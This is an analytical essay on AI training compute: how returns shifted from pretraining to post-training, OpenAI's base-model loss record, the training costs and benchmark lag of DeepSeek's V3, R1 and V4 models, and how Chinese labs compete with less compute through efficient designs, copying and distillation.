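Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute once the reasoning methods existed. A simple formula shows what follows:

capability = a × ln(P) + b × ln(R)

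P is pretraining compute, R is post-training compute, and a and b measure how much each contributes to capability. An extra FLOP adds a/P when spent on pretraining and b/R when spent on post-training. If a and b are equal, tripling P adds as much capability as tripling R, but an extra FLOP adds P/R times as much when spent on post-training. When P is 100 times R, it adds 100 times as much.

The advantage falls as R grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. The table starts with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of post-training compute, and holds pretraining constant.

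| Month | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Growth in total over four months | Return on post-training relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – | 100 times |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.1× | 10 times |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8× | Equal |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× | A tenth |

The first tenfold increase in post-training adds little compute, but the third needs more than five times the whole compute budget. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by its electrical power, was growing only about threefold a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected the growth of post-training to slow within little more than a year. By xAI's own account of how it divided the compute, it had already reached the third row with Grok 4.

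Both compute and the time needed to build and test training tasks limited post-training. Each attempt at a task also uses more compute with a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller base model for GPT-5 because scaling up post-training on one the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too long while Anthropic was ahead in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, which may have influenced the choice.

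The formula slightly overstates the gains from reinforcement learning, because reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, greater inference compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months. It found faster progress on three of four measures after these changes. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. So the gain per FLOP was large in the skills that labs trained for, and some of the compute moved from training to use.

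Once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, a lab that wants a much better model has to scale up both. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-6, but it has published evidence on how good its pretraining has become.

### The record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki released the loss of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models as they are right after pretraining. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. A lower loss means the model predicted the code better.

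Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the bits needed per token. Bits per token do not directly measure whether a model can write working code.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than both. OpenAI's other gains over those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, so its products improved greatly without much improvement in its base models. That changed with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, and the loss has fallen quickly since.

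In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In compression terms, the yearly saving rose from about 0.03 to 0.23 bits per token. At those rates, the loss fell by roughly 0.12 in the nine months to GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 0.07 in the more than three years before.

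The factor of seven depends on how the lines are drawn. METR has since given a range of four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

### What could explain the acceleration

The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. On a chart by date, a model that used thirty times the compute with old methods looks the same as one that used three times the compute with methods ten times as efficient.

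A possible cause is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and stock of chips kept growing, then solved the problem and applied everything at once. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticised METR for leaving out this explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's guess, about five or six months separate Spud from the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for one or more further runs of three to four months.

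The loss record gives this account some support. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older, so OpenAI spent the first part of the steep decline regaining a level it had already reached with a far more expensive model. A line from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would cover 21 months instead of nine and be less steep. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is a one-off and progress should be slower over the next year. Pachocki, by contrast, writes that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

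Measurement error is a weaker explanation, though the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better in general. Ivanov tested that objection on 19 open-weight models by measuring their loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measurements agreed closely, and the choice between them hardly affected the results. OpenAI's own models could still behave differently.

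When the loss began to fall faster, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index began to rise faster. In a note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by working longer on a problem. A lab can raise its benchmark scores by improving this skill without changing its base model, as OpenAI did before 2026. It can also improve the base model while progress in this skill slows. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its research papers.

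Anthropic's data fits the first half of that idea. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had raised capability greatly with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling steadily before then. The two companies used different test data, so comparing the curves can't show which has the better base model.

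Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress in the best open-weight models came from something other than better pretraining, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. These models improved by 13.3 index points a year, while capability at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year among open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov thinks the share may be different for closed models.

### How long a better method stays private

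OpenAI made both advances with one of the world's largest supplies of compute. It has disclosed how much its pretraining has improved but not the methods it used, and Pachocki hesitated to release even the loss figures because they help competitors see where OpenAI stands. A large lab that keeps a method secret can also use it immediately in its biggest runs.

When the leading lab keeps a better training method secret, its lead in effective compute becomes larger than its lead in compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is about 11 months behind. If the leader also has a private method that triples its efficiency, the gap in effective compute is thirtyfold and the lag becomes ln 30 / ln 12 = 1.37 years, or about 16 months. The extra five months disappear when the follower learns the method.

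Other labs often learn a leader's training methods. The best example is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced and other labs then adopted. The blogger nostalgebraist broke down the Epoch Capabilities Index by lab in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did not double until late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. The data is too sparse to rule out another explanation, that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

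If the reinforcement-learning explanation is right, the method took about a year to have its full effect at Anthropic, another well-supplied lab. Even knowing that the method worked, Anthropic had to build training tasks, run experiments and find the chips. Meta had the chips, but it released Llama 4 more than six months after o1 without a reasoning model.

The capabilities that new methods produce also spread quickly. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities in less than a year. A lab can therefore lose a particular advantage within a year and still stay ahead if it has enough compute to keep finding new ones.

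## DeepSeek: strong models from a small training budget

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, is the best-known case of a developer coming close to the frontier with little compute. In January 2025 its reasoning model R1 scored one point below OpenAI's o1 on a widely used index. The company had put the cost of the final training run of V3, which R1 is built on, at less than $6 million. A lab that could do this repeatedly would disprove the claim that large compute is necessary. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently doubts that his lab can. In leaked remarks to investors in 2026, he blamed a shortage of compute for the whole gap between China and the United States.

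### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described its methods in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture of experts, a model whose parameters are partly divided into groups called experts. A small part of the network, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. A model of the same size with every parameter active would need about 18 times as many operations per token.

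Routers often send most tokens to the same few experts, which wastes the rest. Labs usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with an adjustable bonus on each expert's score. After every training step, the bonus falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs when it runs. For every token it reads, a language model calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and stores them in a cache so that it can refer back to the token later. The cache grows with the length of the text. V3 instead stores a short compressed vector for each token and rebuilds most of the keys and values from it. This makes V3 cheap to serve but does little to explain why it was cheap to train.

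8-bit arithmetic made training cheaper. Labs had mostly trained with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but take twice the memory and about twice the time on the same chip. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation and, by its own account, was the first to show that this works for an extremely large model. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. It partly made up for the slower links by having the chips exchange data while they were calculating.

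V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pretraining used 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second, roughly a sixth of the H100's specified 8-bit speed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted DeepSeek's training figures. But that rate is plausible for a large run, so the reported chip-hours fit the size of the model DeepSeek released.

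### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek worked out the cost by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says its cost figure for V3 covers only the official training run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data, and because it is based on a price per chip-hour, it also leaves out researchers' pay. The cost of that work is not public. GPT-4.5's final run used at most about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024. If V3's run also used a tenth of DeepSeek's R&D compute, all of that compute would have cost about $56 million.

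Renting a cluster for one training run is also much cheaper than buying one. At the capital cost per H100e that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1, a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $96 million, or 17 times the published cost of training V3. A lab that does research all year needs a cluster for much longer than the two months V3's training took.

The post-training figure is also incomplete. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of a model from its R1 series, and the table leaves out the compute that went into that model.

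Still, V3's final run used little compute for a model of its quality. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, though it was behind both on factual questions in English and slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

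### R1 and the ordinary pace of progress

DeepSeek built R1 on the V3 design, as it did every model it released before V4, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The main addition was reinforcement learning. On 23 January 2025, Artificial Analysis scored R1 at 89, second only to o1 at 90, according to 宋 (2026) in *压力给到梁文锋一边了*, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, also describes R1 as matching o1 in reasoning at a much lower training cost.

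R1's compute must include the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain V3. If reinforcement learning added a fifth of that, the total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's guess for o1 is 4 × 10^25, so on these estimates DeepSeek matched the frontier with a tenth of the compute.

DeepSeek may simply have been following the ordinary trend in algorithmic efficiency, a few months behind the leaders. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out six or seven months before V3. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, an American lab repeating GPT-4o's training in December 2024 would have needed about half as much compute as the original run.

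The trend explains only part of the saving. OpenAI released the first version of o1 four months before R1, and four months of the trend accounts for a factor of 1.4 out of the ten, which leaves a factor of seven. The comparison with Llama 3.1 also leaves about seven, since five months of progress accounts for a factor of 1.6 out of 11. But neither model is a good basis for comparison. The o1 figure is a guess, and if the true number were a third of it, DeepSeek's unexplained advantage would shrink to a factor of a little over two. Llama 3.1 is easy to beat on efficiency because Meta used a design in which every parameter is active.

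R1 also came at a good time for a lab with few chips. V3's pretraining had used more than 500 times as much compute as its post-training, so a little reinforcement learning could bring a large improvement. But a lab with a few thousand chips could not keep up for long once the leaders began to scale up their own reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o3 three months after R1.

DeepSeek trailed by about four months on reasoning and somewhat more on general ability. Its training methods were probably also better than the trend would predict, perhaps by a factor of two to seven. If it trained on the outputs of stronger American models, part of that factor came from the compute used to train those models.

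### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's next new architecture came 16 months after V3. On 24 April 2026, the company released previews of two open-weight models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate their pretraining compute with the same formula.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
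| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

At the speed the H800s reached on V3, V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 7.9 million chip-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. This estimate omits post-training, which was more elaborate than V3's. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilled its own specialists into one model by training it to imitate them all.

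V4-Pro used three times V3's pretraining compute. The largest training runs had been growing faster, at about fivefold a year, a rate that would give more than eightfold growth over the 16 months between the two models. xAI's Grok 3 used at least ten times as much compute as V4-Pro and was released 14 months earlier.

Most of V4's improvements concern long texts, where referring back to earlier tokens uses most of the resources. V4 merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens, four at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others. In the layers that merge four, it then uses only the most relevant merged entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek also switched to the Muon training algorithm, which it says reaches a given loss in fewer steps.

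The two V4 models offer a rare view of what compute adds, because their methods barely differ. V4-Pro used about four times as much compute as V4-Flash and has nearly six times as many total parameters. The extra compute and parameters mostly improved knowledge of facts. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55% on a test of short factual questions, while V4-Flash scored 30%. The gap was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge (73.5% and 68.3%), and on school arithmetic (92.6% and 90.8%), and V4-Flash scored higher on a Chinese mathematics test. DeepSeek also found that V4-Flash did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning when it could think for longer, though it fell behind on the hardest agentic tasks.

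V4-Flash also beat V3.2 on most of the same tests with about a third of the active parameters, although it scored lower on one coding test, 57% against 64%. Better methods reduced the compute DeepSeek needed.

### Three to six months, or eight

DeepSeek said V4-Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning, and estimated from this that the model was 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluates AI models for the US government, ran its own tests in April and put V4-Pro about 8 months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

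CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, because a developer that picks them afterwards can leave out those on which its model did badly. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of them were not public. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and kept it private, so no lab could have trained on its tasks.

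To convert the benchmark scores into a time lag, CAISI fitted a statistical model like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but without a separate slope for each benchmark and with equal weight for each field. Each 200-point increase on its scale triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4-Pro scored 800. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI then compared V4-Pro's capability with the trend line for American models to see when they had reached the same level.

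| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

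The two software tests are the most revealing. V4-Pro scored 5 points below Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 points below it on the private one. The public gap may be smaller because DeepSeek trained heavily on similar tasks, as labs commonly do, or because the public test was too easy to separate good models. The mathematics problems were almost certainly too easy to do so, since every mathematics score in the table is above 90%.

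CAISI's result has weaknesses too. The agency belongs to a government that is competing with China, and nobody outside the agency can check PortBench. CAISI committed to the tests in advance, but it could still have chosen fields where American models are strong. V4-Pro's score on the hacking test is partly an estimate from a subset of the challenges. But CAISI was careful to run V4 at its highest reasoning setting with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond.

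Eight months is the better estimate, mainly because of the private tests. DeepSeek's estimate concerns reasoning, where its model was strongest. Even by DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro only approached Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, in an internal test of agentic work.

However, V4-Pro was cheap. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar price and ability, and V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

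### The chips behind the models

DeepSeek named the type and number of chips it used to train V3, but the evidence for V4 is indirect. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that lets chips calculate and communicate at the same time, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It sped up inference and similar work by 1.5 to 1.73 times, but tests of that work do not show which chips trained V4. DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version, and it checked its other low-level code against versions written for Nvidia chips. This suggests that Nvidia chips did at least a large part of the training.

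The number of chips DeepSeek has is also uncertain. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of an investor meeting, according to which DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in 2026, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed that the minutes were authentic. If the minutes are accurate, V4-Pro finished training before most of the chips arrived. That is quite possible, since its pretraining would have taken only about 65 days on 5,000 H800s. DeepSeek therefore would not have needed a hidden stock of chips to pretrain a model of V4's published size, but it may have had one, because the experiments and post-training could have used many more chips.

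According to the same minutes, DeepSeek is adapting its models to Huawei's chips, and Huawei's main problem is making enough of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Good software for Huawei's chips would help DeepSeek, but DeepSeek would still have to compete with every other Chinese lab for the chips.

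### What Liang told investors

The investor meeting took place in May 2026, around the time DeepSeek raised its first outside money, about $7.4 billion. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the leak to 23 July. In Zhang's account, Liang said that differences in talent, models and applications all stemmed from differences in compute. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports Liang's estimate that China was 6 to 18 months behind because it lacked compute, not talent. According to the minutes, DeepSeek itself was 12 to 18 months behind, with about a twentieth of the American leaders' computing power. The company hoped to reduce the lag to three to six months.

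Oddly, DeepSeek's founder gave a longer lag than either DeepSeek's technical report or the US government. He may have been allowing for models that American labs had trained but not released. He was also asking investors for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he had made the same complaint before he needed their money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

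Liang's figure of one-twentieth does not match the chip count. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, 87 times DeepSeek's reported 20,000, and even SpaceXAI had 31 times as many. Liang may have meant the compute used to train comparable models, or DeepSeek may have rented more than it owned. By the formula used for the other labs, a twentyfold gap implies a lag of about 14 months, which fits Liang's range. CAISI's 8-month lag implies only about a fivefold gap, so by that measure DeepSeek did much better than its chips alone would predict.

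Liang also said that the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports him saying that DeepSeek's compute supports models of only around ten billion parameters, presumably active ones.

His remark about the funding looks wrong at first. Training such a model on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take

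6 × 800 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

or about 130 million H800-hours. At $2 an hour the rent would be roughly $260 million, a small part of $7.4 billion. But 20,000 chips would need nearly nine months for the run. To finish in three months, DeepSeek would need about 60,000 chips, which would cost around $2.8 billion at the price of Colossus 1, if anyone could sell them to a Chinese lab. Experiments, reinforcement learning on so large a model and serving it to users would come on top. Liang's claim is probably an exaggeration, but the published cost of V3's final run is an even worse guide to what a frontier model costs a lab.

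The longer extracts in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation that Liang has not confirmed, complicate his argument. He did call the talent shortage temporary, saying that training would end it within two or three years. But when an investor asked about post-training, he said that DeepSeek trailed OpenAI and Anthropic mainly in high-quality human-labelled data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast it could catch up. He said the American labs had started earlier, and he expected China to largely solve the problem within a year. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers, he said, were working on labelling.

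That contradicts the statement that compute explains everything. Liang was also inconsistent about money, since in another answer he said DeepSeek could not afford as much expert labelling as its American rivals. He may have meant that more compute would have let DeepSeek start earlier. But taken at face value, his answers imply that DeepSeek was also short of labelled data, which more chips would not fix. This fits what happened at Meta and xAI, which both had plenty of chips and still needed better post-training.

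### A small model in late 2026

Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro, with better agentic abilities, on 13 August. Four weeks later DeepSeek began to replace it with a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) describes as the smallest member of a new family. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, but only 8 billion are active when it processes input and 16 billion when it generates output. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash gets better results than V4-Pro because of new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. Since 14 September DeepSeek has sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, and it will do so until V4.1 Pro is ready.

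In DeepSeek's own charts, V4.1 Flash had the highest scores on several tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and automation. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) reports that it still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on difficult science questions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) describes early outside tests, which suggested that the model was unusually cheap for its ability but did not show a clear lead in ability.

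The October rankings supported the outside testers' findings. On 27 October an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind 13 other models, 宋 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so DeepSeek was no longer the leading Chinese lab on that measure. The large fall from second place in January 2025 overstates how far DeepSeek has slipped, because R1 was its best model and V4.1 Flash is the small model in its family. On the same version of the index, V4.1 Flash scored a point higher than Grok 4.6, whose developer, SpaceXAI, has perhaps 30 times as many chips. As of 19 November DeepSeek had not released V4.1 Pro.

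DeepSeek's chips also have to serve a growing number of users. On 4 November, DeepSeek Harness, the company's tool for building agents, had 1.54 million users. They consumed about 92 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's own servers that day, nearly three times as many as V4-Pro was pretrained on. Processing all of them afresh with V4.1 Flash, at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, would have taken at least 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At a sixth of their specified speed, 20,000 H100-class chips would deliver less than half of that in a day. DeepSeek must therefore have had more chips by then or reused stored results for most of the tokens, which is possible when agents reread the same material.

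DeepSeek charges twice as much during peak hours as at other times. In mid-November, its limits on free users led to public discussion of whether it was short of compute. 宋 cautions that limits and peak prices cannot show how large any shortage is. American labs have also rationed their models, as Anthropic did in the spring, but Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 within weeks, and DeepSeek has no comparable supplier.

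## Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance: following the frontier with less compute

Several Chinese labs are near the frontier, and by October 2026 DeepSeek was no longer the closest. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, scored 14 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. The others include Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which develops its models in a division called Seed. Good timing might explain one strong model such as DeepSeek's R1, but it doesn't explain well why several labs keep releasing models within a year of the leaders. Most of these labs have very little compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and a fourth lab, MiniMax, combined.

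### Scores and lags in 2026

| Lab | Model | Date | Parameters | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Dola-Seed 2.0 | By March 2026 | – | 39 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on Arena |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Reportedly ahead of closed models on a coding benchmark |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | About 3 trillion | 46 on the Artificial Analysis index (leader: 58) |
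| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | By September 2026 | – | About 75% of one firm's engineering tasks done "reasonably well" |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | 750 billion | – |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best-established score, which put it ahead of the best models from Meta and SpaceXAI. Its predecessor, K3, attracted more attention. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes K3 as reportedly the first open-weight model to beat closed rivals on a major coding benchmark.

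In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the co-founder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, said that GLM-5.2 and two older Kimi models could handle about three quarters of engineering tasks at a fifth of the cost of American models. He added that American models were still better on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that matter for measuring how far behind Chinese labs are.

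The ByteDance figure needs converting. It comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as relayed in CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead* (2026), which describes the 39 points as a lead of 2.7%. (Osmonbekov gives the same percentage but names DeepSeek as the runner-up.) A percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. Arena points translate into votes, and the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

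1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Epoch AI notes that voters also preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time. So in March the best American model led the best Chinese model by about as much as OpenAI's flagship led its budget version. Voters hardly notice a difference of this size, but some harder benchmarks show it clearly.

Freedom Frequency estimated in November 2026 that Chinese labs as a group were six to nine months behind the frontier. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a six-month lag corresponds to a 3.5-fold gap (12^0.5) and a nine-month lag to a 6.4-fold gap. The actual gap in compute is about tenfold, so Chinese labs seem to get 1.5 to 3 times as much out of their chips as the formula predicts.

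### Inventing better methods

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might make up the difference. It could develop better algorithms and data faster than they do, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only the first could put the lab ahead, since the other two can at best bring it level with its rivals. Any of the three closes the gap only if it helps the lab more than its rivals, because the gap stays tenfold if both sides halve the compute they need.

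Analysts who credit Chinese engineering point mostly to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones and needs more compute as the text gets longer. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of attention calculations by an order of magnitude because they "had less compute to work with". In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan cited a sparse form of attention that DeepSeek developed and Zhipu then adopted, and a hybrid design from Moonshot that can take in up to a million tokens with far less compute and memory.

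Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). GLM-5.4 would then need only about a quarter to a third as many parameters as those models, but nobody outside Zhipu has confirmed the claim.

Chinese labs publish many of these inventions, so richer labs can use them too. In October 2025, ByteDance researchers released Ouro, a model that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly instead of adding more layers. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. If the reports are right, OpenAI benefited from the idea and could apply it with far more chips.

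Ho doubts that labs with less compute invent faster, since richer labs can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The language models, scaling laws and reasoning methods that the whole field now uses came from OpenAI and Google, though Ho concedes that those labs may not have needed their compute to come up with these ideas. He also thinks poorer labs have an advantage in trying unusual designs, because a failed run costs them less.

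### Copying methods

Ho's most striking example of copying comes from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's appearance. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture, training objective or training tricks, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

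The example shows that a rival can rebuild much of a breakthrough from an outline. It is weaker evidence about language models, because training AlphaFold 2 took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A university team could make several attempts at that size, but a lab with a few thousand chips gets perhaps one or two attempts a year at a frontier language model.

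Reasoning models are a closer match. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Ho has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. That is hearsay, and it seems to conflict with evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning took about a year to have its full effect on Claude. Both could be true, since getting a method to work once is much easier than building thousands of training tasks for it.

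Ho thinks copying can't close a tenfold gap. Even a lab that learned a rival's recipe on the day of release would need about three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Zhipu and MiniMax still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy. Ho also cites a study of spillovers in other industries, in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2 to 3%, an effect far too small to make up a factor of ten. Researchers and ideas also move in both directions, and many Chinese researchers choose to work in the United States.

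### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the method that plainly favours followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek measured how much ability distillation transfers by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs and testing them on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
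|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI found that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. The MATH result is less informative because MATH is easy for current models. The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's MATH score but scored only 9 points above chance on GPQA, a four-choice test.

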